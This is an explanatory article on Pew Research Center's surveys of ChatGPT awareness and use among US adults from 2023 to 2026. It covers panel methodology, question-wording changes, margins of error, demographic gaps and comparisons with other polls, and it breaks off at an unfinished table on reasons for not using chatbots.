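# Pew Research Center's surveys of ChatGPT awareness and use among US adults and teens

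## How Pew measures ChatGPT use

Pew Research Center is an American organization that conducts opinion polls and studies social and demographic trends. It takes no policy positions, and its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts, is its main funder. Since March 2023, it has asked national samples of Americans about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late November 2022. Pew found that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, and 44% were using it in February 2026. Pew surveys teenagers separately, using a different sample.

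Pew asked about ChatGPT specifically, rather than about chatbots or large language models (the type of AI system that runs them) in general. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), it did so because ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, and the media and the technology industry were paying close attention to it. As rival chatbots arrived, a question about ChatGPT alone captured less of people's chatbot use, and Pew changed the question in 2026.

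### From a mailed letter to a percentage

Pew surveys adults through the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 US adults who take its surveys regularly. People can't volunteer for the panel. Instead, Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's master list of residential addresses and mails them an invitation, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. It asks for the adult with the next birthday in each household, so that the person most eager to take part can't select themselves. After that adult completes a first survey, Pew invites them to join the panel. Pew recruited members who joined before 2018 through random calls to landlines and cellphones.

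Pew then surveys the panel in waves, each with its own dates and sample of panel members. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) documents every step of the wave of February 17–23, 2026. Pew sampled 5,854 panelists. Those who take surveys online got an email, a text message if they had agreed to texts, and up to two reminders. Those who prefer the phone got a postcard and then up to six calls from an interviewer. Everyone could earn between $5 and $15. Pew obtained 5,119 usable interviews, 4,930 online and 189 by phone, for a response rate of 87%. It excluded seven others after checking for careless answering, such as always picking the first option.

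Those 5,119 people differ from the US adult population because Pew deliberately included extra Asian adults so that it could report on them separately, and because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Weighting corrects for both by counting each respondent as somewhat more or less than one person. Each panelist starts with a weight that reflects their chance of recruitment. Pew adjusts the weights until the panel matches outside benchmarks for the population, does the same for the people who completed the wave, and then trims the most extreme weights. Each published percentage is the weighted share of respondents who gave a particular answer.

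The benchmarks include age, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote and frequency of internet use. This last benchmark matters because heavy internet users have far more occasion to try ChatGPT, and a panel that answers mostly online could easily include too many of them. Pew was already weighting on internet use in July 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023).

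Pew's panel ran entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, and Pew supplied tablets and data plans to members without home internet. Since then, new members have been able to answer by phone instead. The ChatGPT figures for 2023 and 2024 therefore come from web answers alone, while Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2025) lists 184 phone interviews out of 5,123 for the 2025 wave. People who prefer the phone probably use ChatGPT less than average, so including them may have slightly lowered the later figures. Even if none of the 184 had ever used ChatGPT, and each replaced a web respondent with an average chance of having used it, the overall share would fall by only a little over one percentage point before weighting.

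The cumulative response rate in Pew's 2026 documentation is 3%, which is the product of four rates. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active when the wave began, and 87% of the sampled members responded.

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03

Nearly all the nonresponse behind the 3% response rate occurred before anyone saw the AI questions, so the rate doesn't mean that 97% of Americans refused to talk to Pew about AI. The error from nonresponse is the share of people missing multiplied by the difference, after weighting, between them and the people who took part. The response rate alone therefore doesn't measure error, and even a 3% rate causes none if that difference is zero.

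But with 97% of the sample missing, any remaining difference between people who respond and people who don't biases the result by almost its full size. If people who join survey panels were 4 points more likely to use ChatGPT than otherwise similar people who never join, Pew's figure would be about 4 points too high, and the error couldn't be detected from the survey itself. Comparisons between years are more reliable, because a constant bias shifts every year's figure by the same amount and doesn't affect the change. The cumulative response rate was also 3% in July 2023 and in early 2025. That the bias stayed constant is still an assumption, but a reasonable one over three years.

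### Who gets the question

From 2023 to 2025, Pew asked about ChatGPT in two steps. It first asked all respondents whether they had heard a lot, a little, or nothing at all about ChatGPT, which it described as "an artificial intelligence (AI) program used to create text." Only those who had heard a lot or a little, the aware respondents, could go on to questions about use. Pew counts the rest as non-users when it reports on all adults.

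From July 2023, Pew split the sample at random. One half was asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" and the other half was asked about particular uses, such as entertainment. The topline (Pew's document of exact questions and overall answers) in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 164* (2025) shows that the 34% for early 2025 is based on 2,542 people, not the full sample of 5,123.

The filter means that the same survey can yield two correct percentages for use, depending on the base, the group over which Pew calculates them. In July 2023, 24% of aware respondents had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023). About 73% of adults were aware of it. To get the share of all adults, multiply:

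0.24 × 0.73 ≈ 0.175

Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* gives the result as 18%. (Rounded inputs land close to the line between 17% and 18%, so small mismatches of this kind are to be expected for anyone redoing the sums.)

Comparing percentages with different bases can make a rise in ChatGPT use look like a small decline. Pew's 24% for July 2023 is a share of adults who had heard of ChatGPT, while its 23% for February 2024 is a share of all adults. Among all adults, use rose from 18% to 23% between the two surveys. Among adults who had heard of ChatGPT, it rose from 24% to about 35%, calculated by dividing the 23% by the 66% who were aware of it in February 2024.

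### Two breaks in the series

Pew has published five figures for overall ChatGPT use among adults, and they come from three different questions.

| Wave | What Pew asked about use | Who got the question | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ever used it for entertainment, learning or work | All aware respondents | 14% |
| July 2023 | Ever used it | Half of aware respondents | 18% |
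| February 2024 | Ever used it | Half of aware respondents | 23% |
| February–March 2025 | Ever used it | Half of aware respondents | 34% |
| February 2026 | Which of several chatbots they "ever use" | Everyone | 44% |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023) shows that Pew measured use indirectly in March 2023. The survey asked respondents who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had used it for entertainment, to learn something new or, if they had a job, for tasks at work. Pew counted everyone who said yes at least once as a user. That came to 1,337 of the 10,701 respondents, or 12.5% before weighting and 14% after.

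A person who had used ChatGPT only to draft a letter to a landlord could truthfully have answered no to every item, so the 14% is probably a little lower than a direct question would have found. But some of the rise from 14% to 18% is real growth. When Pew repeated the question about learning in July with the same wording, the share of all adults who had used ChatGPT for learning rose from 8% to 14%. The four-point rise can't be divided between growth and the new question, so a trend line should start at 18%, as Pew's own chart does.

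The 2026 change is harder to judge because Pew altered several things at once. Gottfried and colleagues write that use is "up from 34% last year" and put the new wording in a footnote. The chart in Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* marks the change with a dotted line. Neither includes an estimate of how much the change affected the results, but it is possible to reason about the direction of the effect.

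Dropping the filter can only raise the figure, because Pew automatically counted people who had heard nothing about ChatGPT as non-users, and now they can say yes. The effect must be small, though. In February 2026, only 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, and they are unlikely to be knowingly using one. Even if one in ten of them said they used ChatGPT, the total would rise by 1.3 points.

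The new verb has the opposite effect, lowering the share of people counted as users. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would answer yes to "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" but can truthfully answer no when asked which chatbots they "ever use." The number of people like this should grow the longer ChatGPT has been around. Some respondents will not notice the distinction and will answer as they would have before, which reduces the effect but does not reverse it.

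Listing several chatbots may also affect the ChatGPT figure. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), everyone answered yes or no for ChatGPT, half the sample also answered for Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, and the other half for Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, with the names in random order. A person who calls every chatbot "ChatGPT" might have said yes to the old question while using Gemini. Including Gemini in the list makes that mistake less likely, which would lower the ChatGPT figure. However, people who dislike saying no to everything may say yes to the one name they recognize, which would raise it. Pew could test part of this by comparing the ChatGPT answers of people who saw Gemini with those of people who did not, but its topline gives only the combined figure.

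The questions before the list matter too. In 2026, Pew asked respondents whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" before showing them the list, and 49% said yes. People who said no will tend to stay consistent and say no to ChatGPT as well, even if they open it twice a year. Others may remember using it because of the earlier questions. In the older surveys, the question about use came directly after the one about having heard of ChatGPT.

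On balance, the change of verb looks like the strongest of these influences. The old question would therefore more likely have produced a figure above 44% than below it, which makes the new wording a poor explanation for the ten-point rise. This conclusion is inferred. Pew could have measured the effect only by asking a random part of the 2026 sample the old question, and the topline reports only the new question for ChatGPT.

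### The margin of error for a change

Pollsters can account for chance more easily than for the effects of question wording. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled. Kennedy and Atske (2026) call it "wiggle room" in *How precise are polls really?* Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that, at the usual 95% confidence level, a pollster who ran the same survey 100 times would expect the result to be within the margin of error of the true value 95 times.

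The margin of error for the full February 2026 sample is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of 5,119 people would have a margin of about 1.4 points. Pew's margin is larger because it weights the responses, and counting some answers more than others reduces precision. Its 5,119 interviews are about as precise as 3,750 from a simple random sample.

A change between two waves has a wider margin than either figure alone, because both contain chance error. The two errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, so the margins do not simply sum. The rule is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

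margin of change = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

The share rose from 34% in 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, to 44% in 2026, with a margin of 1.6 points. The 2025 margin is larger than the 1.5 points Pew reports for the whole survey because Pew asked only half the sample this question.

√(2.2² + 1.6²) = √7.4 ≈ 2.7

The rise is thus 10 points, give or take 2.7, which is too large for sampling error to explain. The formula assumes two unrelated samples, but both waves come from the same panel, and some people probably answered both. The true margin should therefore be slightly smaller, because someone who had used ChatGPT in 2025 is likely to report using it in 2026 too, so including that person raises both figures.

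All of this concerns only sampling error. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), which covers critics' worry that the number alone gives a misleading picture of a poll's uncertainty. For example, the question wording changed between 2025 and 2026. If the new wording shifted answers by 3 or 4 points, its effect was larger than the 2.7-point sampling margin, which doesn't account for wording changes.

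## How many adults know and use ChatGPT

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, 58% of US adults had heard of it. The table combines the awareness figures in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 164 February/March 2025* (2025) with the use figures from all five waves. The last column is the share of respondents aware of ChatGPT who had used it.

| Wave | Sample size | Had heard of ChatGPT | Use, all adults | Use, aware respondents |
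|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 13–19, 2023 | 10,701 | 58% | 14% | not comparable |
| *Break: Pew starts asking directly about use* | | | | |
| July 17–23, 2023 | 5,057 | about 73% | 18% | 24% |
| February 7–11, 2024 | 10,133 | 66% | 23% | about 35% |
| February 24–March 2, 2025 | 5,123 | 79% | 34% | about 43% |
| *Break: "ever use" replaces "ever used," and everyone gets the question* | | | | |
| February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 | no question | 44% | not available |

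The 2024 dates come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024). Gottfried and colleagues' 2026 topline lists March 11 as the end date for that wave, which looks like a mistake.

### Awareness, and an odd dip

Marist Poll interviewed 1,327 adults on March 20–23, 2023, just after Pew's first wave, for *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023), and 62% had little or no knowledge of ChatGPT. In Pew's survey, 81% had heard "a little" or "nothing at all." The gap probably comes from the answer options. Marist offered "a good amount" between "a little" and "a great deal," while Pew had no option between "a little" and "a lot." This difference has less effect on the share of adults in Pew's survey who had heard at least something about ChatGPT, which is how the table defines awareness.

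Reported awareness then fell from about 73% in July 2023 to 66% in February 2024. A real fall is hard to believe, because ChatGPT gained users over the same months. Chance doesn't explain the drop, since the margin of error for the change is about 2.3 points. Pew used the same wording both times and ran both surveys entirely online. It gives no cause in its toplines or methodology descriptions, and it did not mention the fall when it announced the February results.

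The February sample may have been less familiar with technology than usual. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2024), 22% of the same respondents said they interact with AI at least several times a day, down from 28% in December 2022. Contact with AI is unlikely to have shrunk during ChatGPT's first year, and the figure was back at 27% by August 2024. (There is a duller explanation for the 22%. Pew's trend tables show no general question about AI awareness for February 2024. In other surveys from those years, that question included a definition of AI, which may have reminded people how often they come across it.)

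The sample also had few young adults. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2024) lists 747 respondents under 30 out of 10,133, or about 7%, compared with 760 out of 5,123, or about 15%, in the 2025 wave. Weighting restores young adults to their proper share of the total, but it can't fully correct for any differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

The July 2023 figure could be the outlier instead. If awareness had grown steadily from 58% in March 2023 to 79% in early 2025, it would have been about 68% in February 2024, close to what Pew found, but only about 62% in July 2023. However, awareness of a new product can rise quickly at first, which would fit the July figure well. The published evidence doesn't show which wave is off.

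The drop in awareness in February 2024, whatever its cause, has a limited effect on the use figures. If awareness had held at 73% and 35% of aware respondents had still used ChatGPT, use among all adults would have been about 26% instead of 23%. The 2024 use figure is therefore the least reliable for judging year-to-year growth, but the rise from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 doesn't depend on it.

By 2026, Pew was asking only about awareness of chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot." The share of adults who had heard at least a little about them was 87%, up from 72% in August 2024. The 87% doesn't measure awareness of ChatGPT alone, because a person who recognizes any chatbot can say yes.

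### Growth beyond awareness

Use can grow because more people hear of a product or because more of those who have heard of it try it. Suppose the share of aware respondents who had used ChatGPT had stayed at its July 2023 level of 24% while awareness rose to its 2025 level of 79%:

0.24 × 0.79 ≈ 0.19

If only awareness had grown, use would have risen from 18% of adults to about 19%. It rose to 34%, so nearly all the growth came from greater uptake among people who knew of ChatGPT. The early 2024 estimate that 35% of those people had used it is less reliable than the figures before and after it, because it depends on the odd awareness figure of 66%. Using 73% instead gives about 32%, which still fits a steady rise.

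In early 2025, 46% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, and 20% had heard nothing about it. Most potential new users therefore already knew of it.

### Who uses it

ChatGPT use differs more by age than by any other characteristic Pew reports. The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the formula for the margin of a change to the age-group margins in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) and in the 2026 report.

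| Age | July 2023 | Feb. 2024 | Early 2025 | Feb. 2026 | Rise, 2025–26 | Margin of error for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% | 3 points | ±7.2 |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% | 14 points | ±4.4 |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% | 12 points | ±5.1 |
| 65 and older | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% | 9 points | ±5.3 |

The latest rise among adults under 30 is well within its margin of error, so use in that group could have risen, stayed the same or fallen slightly. The other three rises are too large to be due to chance. The stated margin for the oldest group is wider than it needs to be, because Pew calculates its margins for a result of 50%, and percentages as low as 10% or 19% vary less from sample to sample.

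Because the survey question changed, it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT has run out of new users among young adults. They were the quickest to try it, so they probably include the most people who tried it and stopped, and the new wording probably lowered their figure more than that of any other age group.

The earlier figures for adults under 30 are also imprecise because the samples were small. The half-sample asked about use included only 365 adults under 30 in February 2024 and fewer in July 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023). The 10-point rise between those surveys is about as large as its margin of error. The 15-point rise to 58% a year later is clearer, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

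Between 2023 and 2026, the age gap in ChatGPT use narrowed as a ratio but widened in percentage points. Adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those 65 and older to have used ChatGPT in 2023, and about three times as likely to use it in 2026. The gap grew from 29 percentage points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, then fell to 42 in 2026.

Use varies nearly as much by education. In early 2025, 18% of adults with a high school education or less had used ChatGPT, compared with 33% of those with some college, 51% of those with only a bachelor's degree and 52% of those with a postgraduate degree, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025). A year earlier, the figures were 12%, 23%, 29% and 37%. The gap between adults with only a bachelor's degree and those with a postgraduate degree therefore shrank from 8 points to 1, while use among those with a high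 school education or less rose 6 points.

Some of the education gap in ChatGPT use came from differences in awareness. In March 2023, Pew Research Center found that 41% of adults with a high school education or less had heard of ChatGPT, compared with roughly eight in ten of those with a postgraduate degree. By 2025, majorities at every education level had heard of it, but only 19% of the least educated group had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of postgraduates.

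Identical shares of men and women used ChatGPT in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. In July 2023, by contrast, 29% of men who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, compared with 19% of women who had heard of it. The 2023 figures leave out people who had never heard of ChatGPT. Including them probably wouldn't have narrowed the gap in relative terms, because men were also more likely than women to have heard of it in spring 2023.

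In 2024, overall chatbot use was 11 points higher among men than women. By 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots. The new question wording may have narrowed this gap too, if men made up more of the early users who later stopped. Men still use chatbots more often, with 27% using them daily compared with 20% of women, and they are more likely to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude.

Gottfried and colleagues also break down overall chatbot use in 2026 by income, race and party. Chatbots were used by 41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults, a group that starts at about $155,600 a year for a household of three. Asian adults, whom Pew surveyed only in English, were more likely to use chatbots (70%) than White, Black and Hispanic adults (46% to 49%), even after the researchers accounted for gender, age, income and education. Use was nearly the same among Republicans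 (49%) and Democrats (50%).

### ChatGPT among other chatbots

In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, 6% for Anthropic's Claude and 3% for Character.ai, a service for talking with invented characters. In the same survey, 49% said they use a chatbot of any kind, up from 33% in August 2024, though Pew asked then whether people had "ever used" one.

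Most people who use a rival chatbot also use ChatGPT. Among US adults, 49% use any chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, so only about 5% use a chatbot but not ChatGPT. Since 24% use Gemini, at least 19% must use both Gemini and ChatGPT, assuming that respondents answered the two questions consistently. The percentages for the seven chatbots add up to 116, which means an average of 1.16 chatbots per adult, or about 2.4 per chatbot user.

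Many adults who use chatbots don't use them every day. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily (8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly). Another 10% use them several times a week, and 15% less often. Among adults under 50, about a third use them daily. These figures cover all chatbots, because Pew did not ask how often people use ChatGPT specifically. Some of the 44% of adults who use ChatGPT may open it only a few times a year.

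These figures cover only AI use that people recognize. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read AI-written answers but don't consider themselves chatbot users.

### Comparison with other counts

A national survey by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 29% of Americans use AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). KFF published the survey in June 2026, on the same day as Pew's report. Pew's closest figure is lower, at 20% of adults, even though it includes anyone who ever uses chatbots for medical advice.

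Both results can be right. "AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbots" and may have led some people to count search summaries. "Health information" also covers more than "medical advice." Pew asked separately about diet and fitness and again got 20%, so the share of adults who use chatbots for at least one of the two purposes is between 20% and 40%. Both organizations also found large increases since 2024. But the KFF survey is a poor check on the 44%, because it covers only one purpose and doesn't measure ChatGPT use separately.

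OpenAI's own user counts are even less suitable as a check. The company reports how many people use ChatGPT worldwide each week, including those under 18, while Pew estimates the percentage of American adults who ever use it. OpenAI also measures activity on its service, where one person with two accounts may be counted twice, whereas Pew relies on what people remember and are willing to report.

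ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users worldwide in early 2023, while Pew's March survey found that 14% of US adults, or about 36 million people, had used it. These figures are compatible, since most of ChatGPT's users could have been outside the United States.

Pew's closest measure of weekly use in the United States is its question about how often adults use chatbots. In February 2026, 34% of adults used a chatbot at least several times a week. Another 15% chose "less often", and an unknown part of that group use one about once a week. The weekly share is therefore between 34% and 49% for all chatbots, and probably a little lower for ChatGPT alone.

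## What adults use ChatGPT for and whether they trust it

Since its first survey on the subject, Pew has asked adults whether they use ChatGPT for work tasks, learning something new, and entertainment. All three uses became much more common in two years. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center (2024) with Pew's early 2025 results.

| Have used ChatGPT for | Base | March 2023 | July 2023 | Feb. 2024 | Early 2025 |
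|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at work | Employed adults | 8% | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Learning something new | All adults | 8% | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Entertainment | All adults | 11% | 15% | 17% | 22% |

The top row looks like the most common use in 2025, but only because it leaves out people without jobs. About 59% of adults work for pay, so the share of all adults who had used ChatGPT for work was roughly:

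0.28 × 0.59 ≈ 0.17

Counted this way, work was the least common of the three uses in both 2023 and 2025. Learning overtook entertainment between those years.

The early growth in using ChatGPT for entertainment came mostly from rising awareness. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, the share who had used it for entertainment rose only from 19% to 20% between March and July 2023. In that time, the share who had used it to learn something rose from 14% to 19%. Among workers who had heard of it, the share who had used it on the job rose from 12% to 16%.

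Use of ChatGPT for work kept rising in February 2024, even though reported awareness of it dipped. In that survey, 20% of employed adults had used it for work, and 73% had heard of it and were asked about using it. About 27% of workers who had heard of it had therefore used it for work, up from 16% the previous July. The share of all workers then rose from 20% to 28% in 2025. That 8-point increase is also too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 4 points by a rough estimate from the sample sizes.

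In early 2025, 38% of employed adults under 30 had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 30% of those aged 30 to 49 and 18% of those 50 and older. Use varied more by education. The share was 45% among workers with a postgraduate degree, 36% among those with only a bachelor's degree, 25% among those with some college and 17% among those with a high school education or less.

A year earlier, Pew Research Center had found 33%, 25%, 19% and 8% in the same four groups. Use among workers with the least education showed no statistically clear change between March 2023 and February 2024, then doubled within a year. Postgraduates had been about four times as likely as this group to use ChatGPT for work but were less than three times as likely a year later, although the gap in percentage points grew slightly.

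Young adults were also the most likely to use ChatGPT for the other two purposes. In 2025, 46% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT to learn something and 42% had used it for entertainment, compared with about three in ten adults aged 30 to 49 for each.

### Why the 2026 figures start a new series

In February 2026, Pew asked what people use chatbots for, without singling out ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues report higher percentages than in 2025, but the survey questions were different.

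| Earlier question: "ever used" ChatGPT | Early 2025 | New question: "ever use" any chatbot | Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For tasks at work | 28% of employed adults | For tasks at work | 38% of employed adults |
| To learn something new | 26% of adults | To search for information | 42% of adults |
| For entertainment | 22% of adults | For fun or entertainment | 25% of adults |

The learning and search figures measure different activities, so the difference between 26% and 42% doesn't show growth. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shop's opening hours is searching for information, but probably wouldn't call that learning something new.

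The work item is the easiest to mistake for a trend because its wording is the same in both years, but the 38% covers any chatbot and the 28% covers only ChatGPT. A worker who uses Copilot for all their office tasks and ChatGPT only at home would count toward the 38% but not the 28%. Few adults use a chatbot without also using ChatGPT, but that doesn't show which one they use at work. Counting every chatbot raises the figure, while the change from "ever used" to "ever use" probably lowers it, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

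The 2026 list covers more uses. Besides searching, 24% of adults use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. One in five adults under 30 use them for emotional support.

### Work use in Gallup's surveys

Pew's question about work doesn't measure how often people use chatbots there. A Gallup study with Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

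That is lower than Pew's 38%, even though "AI" is the broader term and includes software few people would call a chatbot, such as tools that transcribe meetings or sort job applications. The most likely reason is that a worker who uses a chatbot once a month can say yes to Pew's question but isn't a weekly user. The match with Pew's 28% for early 2025 is a coincidence, because Pew counted everyone who had used ChatGPT for a work task even once.

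The two pollsters' findings on who uses AI at work are easier to reconcile. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already, which fits the education gap in Pew's data.

Frequent AI users also told Gallup that they spend less time at work searching and writing, but most see no difference in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they put in (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

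### What people type into ChatGPT

OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming studied what people use ChatGPT for by analyzing their messages rather than asking them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* says it covered about 1.1 million, sampled to represent use between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers used automated methods, so no person read the messages.

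*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Practical guidance, such as personalized advice and ideas, accounted for about 29% of use, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Tutoring, which is part of that category, made up roughly 10% of all messages. Information seeking grew from 14% to 24% within a year, which leaves about a quarter for writing. Computer programming and self-expression both had small shares.

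By mid-2025, over 70% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier. Pew found work use rising over nearly the same period. Both can be true because Pew counts people and OpenAI counts messages. For example, someone might send 10 work messages and 10 personal ones a week, then 15 and 40 a year later. Their work use would have grown by half, while its share of their messages fell from 50% to 27%. Pew would count them as one person who uses ChatGPT for work in both years.

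The study also covers only consumer plans. A worker who moves from a personal account to one their employer provides disappears from the data, even if they use ChatGPT more. OpenAI's later releases have the same limitation. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a steady decline in work-related messaging on consumer accounts from July 2024 through December 2025, and OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) describes the balance between work and personal use in early 2026 as in line with past trends. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent, probably understates business and technical use. The data also cover users worldwide, not only those in the US.

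Pew's 2026 survey and OpenAI's data are reasonably consistent where their topics overlap. Searching for information was the most common chatbot use in Pew's survey and a fast-growing one in OpenAI's data. Chatterji and colleagues also found that educated people in well-paid professional jobs used ChatGPT more for work.

None of Pew's lists of purposes includes writing, the most common work-related use in OpenAI's data, and the lists through 2025 also left out everyday advice. A retiree who used ChatGPT only to write a wedding toast could have answered no to every purpose Pew listed.

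### How useful people found it

In March 2023, Pew Research Center asked adults who had used ChatGPT how useful it had been. About a third called it extremely useful (15%) or very useful (20%), while 39% found it somewhat useful and 27% not very or not at all useful. Users under 50 were more likely than those 50 and older to call it extremely or very useful (38% compared with 24%).

These ratings come from the 14% of adults who tried ChatGPT in its first four months, many of whom had probably not yet worked out what to use it for. Expectations were also modest. In a July 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 19% of employed adults who had heard of ChatGPT thought chatbots would have a major impact on their own job.

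Pew's 2026 survey has no direct equivalent to the 2023 question, but it asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt them in several ways. On productivity, 61% said chatbots help and 9% said they hurt. Views on creativity were more divided, with 43% saying they help and 22% saying they hurt. Opinion may well have improved since 2023, but the comparison is biased toward showing improvement. The 2023 question went to everyone who had tried ChatGPT, including people who had given up on it, while the 2026 question went to people who said they currently use chatbots, a group that people who found them useless had probably left.

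### A trust question about one election

In February 2024, Pew asked US adults how much they trusted information from ChatGPT about that year's presidential election, and published the answers as shares of all adults. Dividing these by the 66% who had heard of ChatGPT gives the shares among those who could have a view.

| Trust in ChatGPT's information about the 2024 election | All adults | Aware respondents |
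|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 2% | 3% |
| Some | 10% | 15% |
| Not too much or none at all | 38% | 58% |
| Not sure | 15% | 23% |
| Had heard nothing about ChatGPT | 34% | – |

Most people who knew of ChatGPT distrusted it on this subject, and very few trusted it much. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to distrust it.

Few of the 38% of adults who distrusted ChatGPT's information about the election had used it for that purpose. Only 2% of all adults had, so at least 36 of the 38 points came from people who hadn't. Only 23% of adults had ever used ChatGPT for anything, so at least 15 of the 38 points came from people who had never used it at all.

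People can have good reasons to distrust a source they haven't tried. When Pew published the results, there were reports that chatbots gave misleading answers about the election, and several technology companies had pledged to prevent the misuse of AI in the election. But survey responses given in that setting don't reliably show how much the same people would trust ChatGPT to explain a tax form or suggest a recipe.

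Other pollsters asked broader questions and found more trust. In Marist Poll's 2023 survey, 30% of Americans had a great deal or a good amount of trust in products like ChatGPT to provide accurate information, and 68% had little or none. Verasight's *Nearly half don't trust new AI tools like ChatGPT* found that in April 2024, two months after Pew's survey, 24% of adults agreed that they generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT, 48% disagreed and 28% were neutral.

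The subject and the answer options probably each explain part of the difference from Pew's 2%. Pew offered "some" and "not sure," which together drew a quarter of all adults, while Marist's respondents divided almost entirely between trust and distrust. The measured level of trust depends heavily on the question, but distrust was more common than trust in all three surveys. In Marist's survey, 30% of people with a ChatGPT account had little or no trust, less than half the share among all Americans. Using ChatGPT may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to sign up.

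### News, elections and the errors people notice

Pew's later questions are about chatbots in general. In August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% did so rarely, and 75% never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. A year later, the share who did so at least sometimes had risen to 15%, and the share who never did had fallen to 65%, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Just 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

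In February 2026, between those two surveys, Pew asked a yes-or-no question about news, and only 13% said they use chatbots for it. That is close to the share who do so at least sometimes and far below the 25% to 35% who do so at least rarely. Apparently, many people who rarely do something answer no to a yes-or-no question. This would also lower Pew's other 2026 figures for chatbot use, including those for work.

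Among people who got news from chatbots in 2025, 49% at least sometimes came across news they thought was inaccurate, according to Barrett Media's *AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT Account for Less Than 10% of News Consumption*. Haner gives 57% for 2026. If the two surveys were about the same size, the margin of error for the change is roughly 4 points, so the 8-point increase is probably real.

It doesn't follow that chatbots became less accurate. People who get news from them more often have more chances to meet an error, and people who have read about AI mistakes may look harder for them. The 2025 results by age support this caution: 59% of chatbot news users under 30 noticed inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. Younger people may simply be better at spotting errors, or quicker to suspect them. (Barrett Media misread the 59% as the share of chatbot news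 users who are under 30.)

In 2025, only 24% of news users found it easy to determine what was true, while 33% found it difficult and 42% weren't sure. These percentages can't account for errors that readers don't recognize.

Election use remained uncommon. Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults were using chatbots in October 2026 for information about that year's midterm elections, mostly about candidates or issues. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% from February 2024, because the earlier question covered only ChatGPT and was asked nine months before a presidential election, while the later one covered all chatbots and was asked about three weeks before the midterms.

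### Distrust among people who don't use chatbots

Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Respondents could call any number of them major.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
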